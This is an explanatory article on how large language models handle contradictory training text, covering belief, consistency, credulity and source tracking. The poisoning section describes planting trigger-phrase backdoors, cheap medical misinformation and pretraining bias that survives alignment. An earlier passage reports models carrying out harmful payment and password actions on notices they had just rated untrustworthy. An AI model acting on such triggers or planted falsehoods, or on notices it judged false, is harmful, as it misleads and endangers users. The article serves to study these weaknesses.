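# Consistency, belief revision and adaptability in large language models

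## What belief, consistency and credulity mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The models learn from text by many authors, who often disagree. This text includes textbooks and the errors those textbooks correct, news reports and their later retractions, and both research and propaganda. A model trained on all of it must still answer when a person asks a question, and should change its answer when better information arrives.

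Does training on contradictory text make a model credulous, so that it accepts false claims roughly as easily as true ones? And would a model that kept strictly to logical consistency be worse at changing its beliefs when the evidence changes? The answers depend heavily on what "belief", "consistency" and "credulity" mean for a language model.

### Training, stored knowledge and context

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The usual penalty for a single prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

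For example, suppose that 90 of every 100 documents complete a sentence about a country's capital with the right city and 10 with a wrong one, and that nothing earlier in the documents distinguishes the two groups. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the right city a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. A model that put all its probability on the right city would predict this text less well.

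Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. They reason that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas an internal state of such a model can represent the world falsely and be defective only if it predicts text badly.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of texts, can change that. So can training on human ratings, in which people score the model's answers and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, though it is one aim among several when raters also reward helpfulness, brevity and elegance.

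Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can answer from those weights alone. The context is the text the model has in front of it when it answers: instructions, documents and the conversation so far. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), an intra-memory conflict is a clash within stored knowledge that stems from contradictions in the training data and can make a model uncertain and unstable. A context-memory conflict is a clash between the context and stored knowledge, as when a model reads that an office-holder it knows from training has since resigned. Because the context does not alter the weights, a model can correct itself in one conversation and give the old answer in the next.

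### Belief as behaviour

Researchers who deliberately implant false claims in models use a behavioural test of belief. They say a model believes a claim when it consistently answers and acts in accordance with it. This test does not show whether the model experiences anything. Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word. Some regard all such talk as an anthropomorphic mistake. Others, as in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), hold that models may have beliefs in a modest sense, much as animals may, without having them in the way humans do.

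The most important word in the definition is "consistently". A model that repeats a sentence from its training but doesn't use it when the subject comes up indirectly does not believe it in this sense. For this reason, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) grades beliefs by depth. Its tests include whether the model applies a claim in related tasks and maintains it when challenged.

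In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models behave regularly enough for the definition to apply. They used three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area, they gave a model 16 requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, drives all 16 answers. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some of the answers ranked the rest correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. For single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, "belief"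 is therefore a useful predictor of what a capable model will do, though longer tasks may give different results.

The same experiments make it less clear whether a belief belongs to the model's weights or to a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. The weights give the model a tendency toward some answer, but a particular run, with its own context, can reach a different one.

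A model's actions can also contradict its stated judgements. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, showed five models 196 false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes of plan. Each model first rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it using simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action for between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Part of this is obedience, since the models acted less often on both false and legitimate notices when the direct request was removed. Asking for a rating also affected behaviour. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A stated judgement is therefore only partial evidence of belief, and asking for it may change the belief it is supposed to measure.

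### Four kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency; some definitions in use contradict each other. Four kinds of consistency matter for belief and belief revision.

A model is logically consistent when all the claims it holds at a given time can be true together. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. These answers are contradictory only when all three are taken together, so a test that checks claims in pairs would miss the contradiction.

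Degrees of belief can conflict even when an agent accepts no contradictory claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with a confidence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If the agent pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false, it spends $105 and gets back $100 either way.

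Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put seven current models through a harder check, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

Here X might be a reported event and z whether its source is careful or careless, which the model had to judge from a track record. Each probability came from a separate call, so the model could not see its other answers and make them agree. The probabilities that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave directly for X differed from the sums calculated from their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models did worse, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, or when the event was a chain of linked claims.

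A model may give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Potash asked some items in three wordings to separate this instability from real disagreement among a model's probabilities. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average disagreement, 0.26 on the log-odds scale (near even odds, 0.1 on that scale is about 2.5 percentage points), and were about equally sensitive to wording. After a correction for wording, the disagreement was 0.11 for GLM, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking GLM several times and averaging its answers would therefore remove much of its disagreement, whereas Gemini's probabilities disagreed regardless of wording.

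Accuracy does not guarantee this kind of consistency either. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but stayed consistent across all logical reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time. Double negatives and contrapositives (turning "if it rained, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it did not rain") caused the steepest drops. The reasoning model o4-mini, by contrast, stayed consistent 96.9% of the time.

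**Over time.** A model is consistent over time when it gives the same answer later as it gave earlier. This is the only kind of consistency that by definition conflicts with changing one's mind, because the others compare answers that rest on the same evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on Monday a model gives three possible causes of a fault the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. On Tuesday an inspection rules out the last one. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, sets that cause to zero and scales the others up in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If the model had left the first two unchanged, the total would have been 0.8, so coherence requires the change in this case.

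Logical consistency applies to the beliefs a model holds at one time, so a model can change its beliefs and remain consistent. If it holds "the bridge is open" on Monday and "the bridge is closed" on Tuesday, the second belief contradicts the first, but neither day's beliefs contain a contradiction. Within each day, the model can also give the same answer however the question is worded. AGM theory, the standard logical theory of rational belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, requires a set of beliefs to be consistent after a change but doesn't require it to stay the same.

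In practice, a method of enforcing consistency might still slow belief revision or push it in the wrong direction. Novikova and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may sometimes reflect a model's ability to adapt to different contexts or users. That is plausible for differences between contexts, or between earlier and later answers, but it doesn't justify holding two incompatible claims in the same context. They also point out that a model can be perfectly consistent and factually wrong.

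### Credulity and its two errors

Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, define credulity as a marked lack of "vigilance and discrimination". This is a better measure than how readily someone believes things, the everyday sense of the word, because believing readily is no fault when the claims are true. They also note that some people are highly credulous and highly mistrustful at once, which would make no sense if credulity were just extreme trust. Similarly, the philosopher Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects a general right to trust any speaker without evidence, but accepts that people gain knowledge from what others tell them, provided they can assess the speaker.

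Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, makes the distinction measurable. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes four outcomes, in which a judge accepts a true claim, rejects a false one, rejects a true one (a miss) or accepts a false one (a false alarm). Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a tendency to accept or reject claims whether or not they are true. The kind of credulity that matters for belief revision is poor discrimination that leads a judge to accept false claims. When a judge with the same poor discrimination tends to reject claims, the result is blanket distrust.

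Take two models with invented acceptance rates, each reading 500 true and 500 false reports:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 90% (450) | 80% (400) |
| False reports accepted | 85% (425) | 10% (50) |
| Discrimination (the gap) | 5 points | 70 points |
| Share of accepted reports that are true | 51% | 89% |
| Total errors | 475 | 150 |

Model B is the better reviser, because the reports it accepts usually move it closer to the facts. Model A looks more open-minded, since it accepts more reports, including more of the true ones, but its acceptance is almost no evidence that a report is true. Half of all the reports were true, compared with 51% of those it accepted. Signal detection theory expresses how well each model separates true reports from false ones as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal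 curve. *d′* is about 0.25 for A and 2.1 for B.

Model B misses 100 true reports where A misses 50, and some misses do serious harm. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* points out that ignoring a true warning can be fatal, while heeding a false one leads to a needless precaution. On the figures above, A's errors do less harm than B's only if a miss is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. In that case, a model that accepted every report unread would do better than A. High stakes may therefore justify believing reports on weaker evidence, but they never favour A's way of choosing which to believe.

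More suspicion does not necessarily make a judge better at telling true claims from false ones, either. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about misleading notices, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct actions on legitimate notices fell from 89% to 48%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41, even though the warning had improved the model's credibility ratings. Michaelian (2010) raised a related objection to Fricker in *In defence of gullibility*, using research on how people detect lies to argue that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. Scrutiny helps only if the signs a judge looks for actually separate true claims from false ones.

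### What contradictory training could produce

A model might be trained on text that disagrees about whether a food additive is safe, where two thirds of the text is medical writing and one third is forum posts. The model might learn a blend, giving "safe" a probability of, say, 0.7 in every context. Or it might learn beliefs tied to context, giving "safe" a probability of 0.95 when the surrounding text reads like medical writing and 0.2 when it reads like a forum. Weighted by the amount of each kind of text, these also average 0.7, so an experimenter has to vary the context to distinguish the two cases.

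Earlier studies that Slocum and colleagues cite suggest that when claims in the training data conflict, models favour the claims that appear more often or those from sources that look trustworthy. Only favouring trustworthy sources requires a model to pick up on signs of where a claim comes from, which it must also do to hold beliefs tied to particular contexts.

General credulity would be a different result, because it concerns claims that the contradictory text never mentions. An experimenter could test for it by measuring how often a model accepts new true claims and new false ones on unrelated subjects, before and after the training, and checking whether the gap between the two rates had narrowed. If both rates rose but the model still told true claims from false ones equally well, it would only have become more willing to accept claims. A model could blend the rival claims about the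 additive, or associate each with its setting, and still judge reports about bridges as well as it did before.

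## What a model learns from text that contradicts itself

### Frequency matching

In the example of the country's capital, the best prediction copied the 90 to 10 split in the documents. The same holds for any split that nothing earlier in the documents helps to predict. If a share *q* of the documents gives answer A, the rest give answer B, and the model gives A the probability *p*, its average penalty is

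L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where *p* = *q*. The penalty is therefore lowest under frequency matching, when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. With *q* = 0.9 and natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.325 at *p* = 0.9, 0.470 at *p* = 0.99 and 0.693 at *p* = 0.5. The penalty is higher at *p* = 0.99 than at *p* = 0.9 because each dissenting document adds 4.6 instead of 2.3.

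The formula does not depend on whether A is true. If three quarters of the documents on a subject repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.75. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would repeat the myth every time, while one that samples from its probabilities would repeat it three quarters of the time.

Real models can depart from frequency matching because they use the same weights for every question rather than keeping a separate tally for each. A model therefore does better when it learns patterns that carry over between questions. The right answer to a sum follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a model can predict it even for a sum it has never seen, but careless slips aren't predictable in this way. This could give correct answers an advantage that the penalty itself doesn't. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked when models learn and forget facts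 during pretraining, found that frequency alone determines neither, and suggested that when a fact first appears may also matter.

### Conflicts stored in the weights

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts on purpose. They wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people, and gave half of these people a second biography that differed in one fact, either the university or the employer. They then continued pretraining four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights) each, on all the biographies, and had the models complete sentences about where each person had studied or worked.

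Each model gave the second biography's version for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies. That is close to the even split one would expect when two claims are equally frequent and nothing favours either.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the logit lens is a technique that shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Pham and colleagues used it on two versions of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. One version was trained on the conflicting biographies and the other on a single biography per person. Both grew steadily more certain up to layer 40. After that, the single-biography version's uncertainty kept falling towards zero, while the conflicting-biography version's uncertainty rose again as the rival answer gained probability. In the other three models, the two versions also diverged this way in the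 late layers.

The model's weights still contained the claim it didn't output. When Pham and colleagues amplified the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that contributed most to that claim, the output switched in 84 to 99% of the invented conflicts. It switched in only 48 to 78% of conflicts about real people and events, where pretraining had already mixed the claims in ways nobody controlled.

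Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism that settles conflicts by collecting the attention heads that mattered in at least half of the cases. Intervening on these heads switched at most 52% of the answers about invented people and at most 29% of those about real subjects. In GPT-2 XL, it switched under 5% for both. They concluded that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. The search was coarse and covered only attention heads, so a shared mechanism could still exist elsewhere in the network.

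If they are right, a model can learn two incompatible claims without reconciling them. The model may give one answer to one wording and the rival answer to another. On the behavioural definition of belief, such a model is better described as lacking a stable belief about the matter than as holding two contradictory ones. A stored conflict also doesn't necessarily make a model easier to correct. In the experiments in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a contrary document in the prompt changed answers about frequently changing facts less often than answers about fixed ones.

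### Whether correct answers have an advantage

In the biographies, neither version was true, so they couldn't be used to test whether truth makes a difference. Mathematics problems can, because a correct solution follows from rules that also apply to other problems. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on problems with both correct and wrong solutions. The main set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, both written out step by step.

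Separate training sets used two kinds of wrong solutions. Random errors were isolated slips, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. Coherent errors came from applying the same false rule to every problem of a type, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. Both kinds appeared equally often and in the same format, so they differed only in whether the errors followed a consistent rule.

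Earlier work usually tested such models by pairwise comparison, which counts how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This method overstates a model's accuracy when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose there are twelve, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.042. The correct answer is twelve times as probable as any wrong one, so the model passes every comparison, but it still gives wrong answers half of the total probability, as frequency matching predicts.

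Krestnikov therefore measured the correct answer's share against every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.5/12) = 0.5. A model that has learned the material and matches its frequencies scores 0.5 regardless of how many forms the error can take, so 0.5 is the null value, the score to expect if correct answers have no advantage. The problems had twelve possible wrong answers on average, and the results below are averages over four training runs.

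| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | One false rule: share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the competing answers were random errors, the largest of these models assigned a probability of 59.0% to the correct answer, nine points more than frequency matching would. The same model's pairwise result, 87.4%, makes this advantage look about four times as large as it is.

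Small models also give some probability to answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured wrong answers. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. With a different training set, in which no problem appeared with both solutions, the correct answer had an advantage from 12 million parameters upwards. Its share at 86 million was 59.4%, almost the same as when problems appeared with both solutions.

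Correct answers had no advantage against a single false rule at any size. The raw shares ranged from 43.5 to 48.8%, but the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among answers of equal length, the shares were close to 50%, as the table shows.

#### Outnumbered answers

The difference between the two kinds of error matters more when false solutions outnumber correct ones. When the false solutions followed one coherent rule, the model usually favored the more common answer. It gave the false answer more probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These percentages are shares of pairs, so they don't show how much probability the false answer received. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would favor the false answer in every pair at either ratio. Krestnikov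 ran this test only on the smallest models, which have 3.5 million parameters and make noisy predictions.

Random errors had a different effect. With two wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching would give the correct answer 33.3%, and with four, 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 44.9% and 36.1%. Differences in length explain part of this excess, but even among answers of equal length, the excess did not shrink as the proportion of wrong solutions rose.

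Random errors also damage a model's output less than errors that follow a coherent rule. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most probable solution, those trained on random errors got 52.8% of problems right and those trained on a coherent rule got 35.5%. This gap can arise even if the models have no preference for truth. If the correct answer has half of the probability and different wrong answers share the other half, the correct one can still be the most probable.

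#### Errors a model can learn to predict

Either simplicity or predictability might protect a coherent falsehood. To separate the two, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on arithmetic in which the wrong answer to *a* × *b* was the right one plus an offset. In one condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets in a fixed table applied. A model could learn this rule and predict the wrong answer to a new problem. Other conditions used the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, or a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned. The tests used problems that had not appeared in training.

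Wrong answers that followed a rule lowered the correct answer's share, compared with random ones, only when the models could learn the rule. The share was 54.5 to 56.8% when the wrong answer was chosen at random, and about the same, 53.2 to 56.1%, when the rule was too complicated to learn. It was 49.3 to 50.7% with a single false rule, between 43 and 45% when one digit determined the wrong answer, and 48 to 49% when two or three digits did.

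The models that scored 43 to 45% still favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer that the training text would have used, giving it 64 to 72% of the probability shared between the two. For the models with 474 million parameters, this means very roughly 43% on the correct answer, 24% on the expected wrong one and the remaining third spread over wrong answers that the text would not have used for that problem. A model that had mastered both the arithmetic and the false table would have matched their frequencies in the text and scored 50%. The shortfall may therefore come from weak arithmetic rather than from a shift towards the false system. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and so could not tell the two apart. The random and learnable training sets also contained different problems, which further weakens the comparison.

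The correct answer did beat one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov offers no tested explanation for this. In another experiment, solutions that used false rules also had to pass checks involving other kinds of problem. The correct answer then won 60 to 71% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 47 to 51% without the checks. This might mean that a false rule does worse when it has to fit with other material. However, Krestnikov didn't measure the correct answer's share in that experiment, and pairwise wins had already misled him elsewhere.

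#### Withdrawn claims and limits

Krestnikov had earlier argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. A correct rule covers many problems, whereas each random error must be stored separately. Replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct answer's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but this gain came entirely from splitting the false answers between two rules. The correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In a second experiment, a single false rule had between 1 and 64 constants to store, and the correct answer's share did not rise with the number of constants. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that more complicated falsehoods are at a greater disadvantage, along with the claims that coherent errors fall below chance and that correct answers have an advantage in models of every size. Compression is still a possible explanation,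 but these experiments did not establish it.

The evidence is also narrow. The largest models had 3.08 billion parameters and processed less than half of their training text, and all the precise measurements come from formal mathematics. Architecture may matter too. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design showed almost no advantage for correct answers (51.2%), while a model of nearly the same size with a newer design showed a clear one (56.8%).

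Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by changing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models favored the true version in only 46 to 49% of comparisons, so they again failed to filter out the consistent falsehood. Replacing names at random could not give a fair test because there were too many possible false versions to add up. None of these models received the later training on human ratings that chatbots get.

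Within these limits, the results suggest that pretraining can teach a model to distinguish true claims from false ones when the errors are scattered, but does not give it a general ability to do so. Popular myths are closer to coherent errors, because many people repeat them in the same form.

### Style as a cue

Krestnikov kept the style of true and false solutions the same. On the web, style varies with the source, and a model can use it to choose between rival claims. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with 1,000 invented people. For each person, they wrote five texts in one style and five in another. The two sets gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on these texts, they counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to each style's version of a fact.

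The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of cases and over the social media version in 60.7%. It favored scientific reports by similar margins and showed no preference between them and newspapers. It favored correctly spelled text over text with errors in 59.5% of cases. Each claim had only one competing version, so 50% would indicate no preference. The model still favored the newspaper version when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the question.

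These preferences are modest on average and vary by type of fact. The model favoured newspapers over novels 80% of the time for birth dates, but only 55% of the time for employers. Pythia-6.9B, another model of about the same size, favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of cases, and within the Pythia family this preference grew with model size.

Li and colleagues proposed that models favour text that shares features with texts that usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added texts in a neutral style that supported one group's version. The model then also favoured that group's claims about the other people, who had no additional texts. When both groups had equal support, its preference stayed near 50%. The same principle could help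 a model learn which speakers are reliable.

Fine-tuning could also undo a preference that came from pretraining. When neutral texts agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, the preference for newspapers over novels disappeared, and when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. This supports the explanation, although Li and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning on invented biographies, not in pretraining.

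A preference for formal text helps a model distinguish true claims from false ones when formal sources are more accurate. But the preference is based on agreement with other text, and it would also lead the model to favor a falsehood written in the style of a scientific report. If most formal sources shared an error, both its frequency and its style would make the model more likely to accept it.

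### Small amounts of coordinated falsehood

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour, shows that a few hundred false documents among billions can be harmful, so their proportion is not all that matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

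Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed hardly changed the attack's success.

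This is compatible with frequency matching, because the relevant frequency is the one that applies in a given context. The trigger appears almost nowhere else, so gibberish follows it nearly every time, and a good predictor should expect gibberish there. The clean text never contradicts this association, however much of it there is. The experiment measured how many examples a model needs to learn something when no other text conflicts with it, so it doesn't show how many documents would overturn a claim that thousands of others support. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related attack, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

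A medical study by Alber, Yang and colleagues comes closer to false belief. They put false medical information into a widely used training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government's patient safety website, AHRQ PSNet. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 machine-written articles of vaccine misinformation that cost five dollars to produce. Harmful output rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language tests did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

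The figure of 0.001% understates how common the falsehood was in text about vaccines. If 0.02% of the original text had been about vaccines (an invented figure), the planted articles would have made up about 5% of the text on that subject. A small campaign can produce a substantial share of the text on a narrow topic, especially one that few other people write about.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove such effects. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), text planted during pretraining biased models towards a chosen side in comparisons of facts and of products. The bias appeared without a trigger, so it could affect any user who asked for such a comparison, and it remained after alignment training.

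The proportion of false text also matters when a falsehood contradicts an established fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, some of it false, such as the claim that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10% of this text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. The rate was 27 to 33% when half the text was false, and it exceeded 55% when 90% or more was false. False answers were therefore still a minority at an even split, probably because the true ones had appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data.

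Models mostly switched from one answer to the other, and answers that matched neither increased little. They tended to switch suddenly, after long stretches in which their preference hardly changed. Their answers shifted more on concrete and common facts than on specialised ones. Repetition had diminishing returns in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), where the rate at which a fine-tuned model believed 40 false facts rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

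A false answer learned in training may also have little influence on what a model does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, and trained matching models on true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. In a game, a simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. Training on false statements raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

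The design of the game explains part of this gap, because the program can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But individual answers also differed. On single questions that distinguished the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave answers that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% after truthful training. Most of these false answers were not yet beliefs by the behavioural definition, which requires a model to act on a claim as well as state it.

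The reverse also happened. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still assigned a higher probability to the true capital in nearly half of the cases, so asking it directly would have suggested that the training had failed in those cases. But the average gap in log-probability between the true and false capitals there had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token, and the model's choices in the game had shifted towards the false one. Contradictory text can therefore bring a model close to changing its answer before any change is visible.

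Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had said that police arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them on charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Across three training runs, 15 of 36 answers said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the requests had not mentioned arson. The number of such answers ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 per run. Some answers repeated the story of the arrests without the false number.

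## How models tie claims to speakers, sources and contexts

Frequency matching is the best a model can do only when nothing earlier in a document helps to predict which answer will follow. Usually something does. Take the earlier example of the food additive, and suppose that medical writing, which makes up two thirds of the text, calls it safe 95% of the time, while forum posts do so 20% of the time. A model that gives "safe" a probability of 0.7 everywhere has an average penalty of 0.611, whereas one that fits its answer to the kind of text has a penalty of

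(2/3 × 0.199) + (1/3 × 0.500) = 0.299

where 0.199 and 0.500 are the lowest possible averages for the two kinds of text. Recognising the source halves the penalty, so pretraining rewards a model for learning who says what.

Tying claims to their sources is the main alternative to treating every claim as true. It lets a model accurately predict both sides of a dispute without accepting both. But training rewards predicting a forum's medical errors just as it rewards predicting medical facts, so a model could learn which sources make which claims without learning which claims are true.

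### The persona hypothesis

No source is right about everything, so a model that tracked speakers one at a time would have no general notion of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group speakers into personas based on features their texts share, such as a formal style or agreement with certain facts. If people who are accurate about medicine write like people who are accurate about history, a model can connect the two groups. It can then infer from a prompt which persona is likely to continue the text, and answer as that persona would. Under this hypothesis, the method works only if truthful speakers in the training data share features.

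Joshi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, would answer truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and the probe beat guessing in five of the six largest topic categories. The model's activity before it answers can therefore help predict whether the answer will be truthful, though not reliably. Joshi and colleagues think this signal probably reflects the question's style or a false assumption in it.

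They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. They also trained one version on untruthful answers and another on ordinary trivia, to check whether practice at answering questions alone would make it more truthful. The table gives the share of truthful answers on the 164 test questions and on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions.

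| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Blood types and the climate have little to do with each other, so a model that improves on one after training on the other has probably learned a way of answering rather than new facts. A quarter of the training examples worked about as well as the full set, which also suggests this. However, a model can exploit patterns in TruthfulQA, such as "no" often being the right answer. On the separate collection, the gain was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten, while the loss after untruthful training was much larger. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new material is therefore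 stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

#### The arithmetic experiment

To find out what structure in the data a model needs, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations that each began with the label of an invented speaker. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning, so one operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). Speakers A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers then tested how the models completed equations in which D, E, F and G used the operator missing from their earlier equations.

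In one version of the data, A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C used it at most 20% of the time. When a speaker's training data lacked one operator, the model followed that speaker's habits on the other three. It gave true answers for G, who had been truthful on them, and false answers for D, who had been untruthful. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. Every true answer still appeared in the data, but no group of speakers was truthful on all the operators, and the model showed no clear pattern. It gave false answers even for G, because the most similar speaker in the training data used the false meaning of the missing operator.

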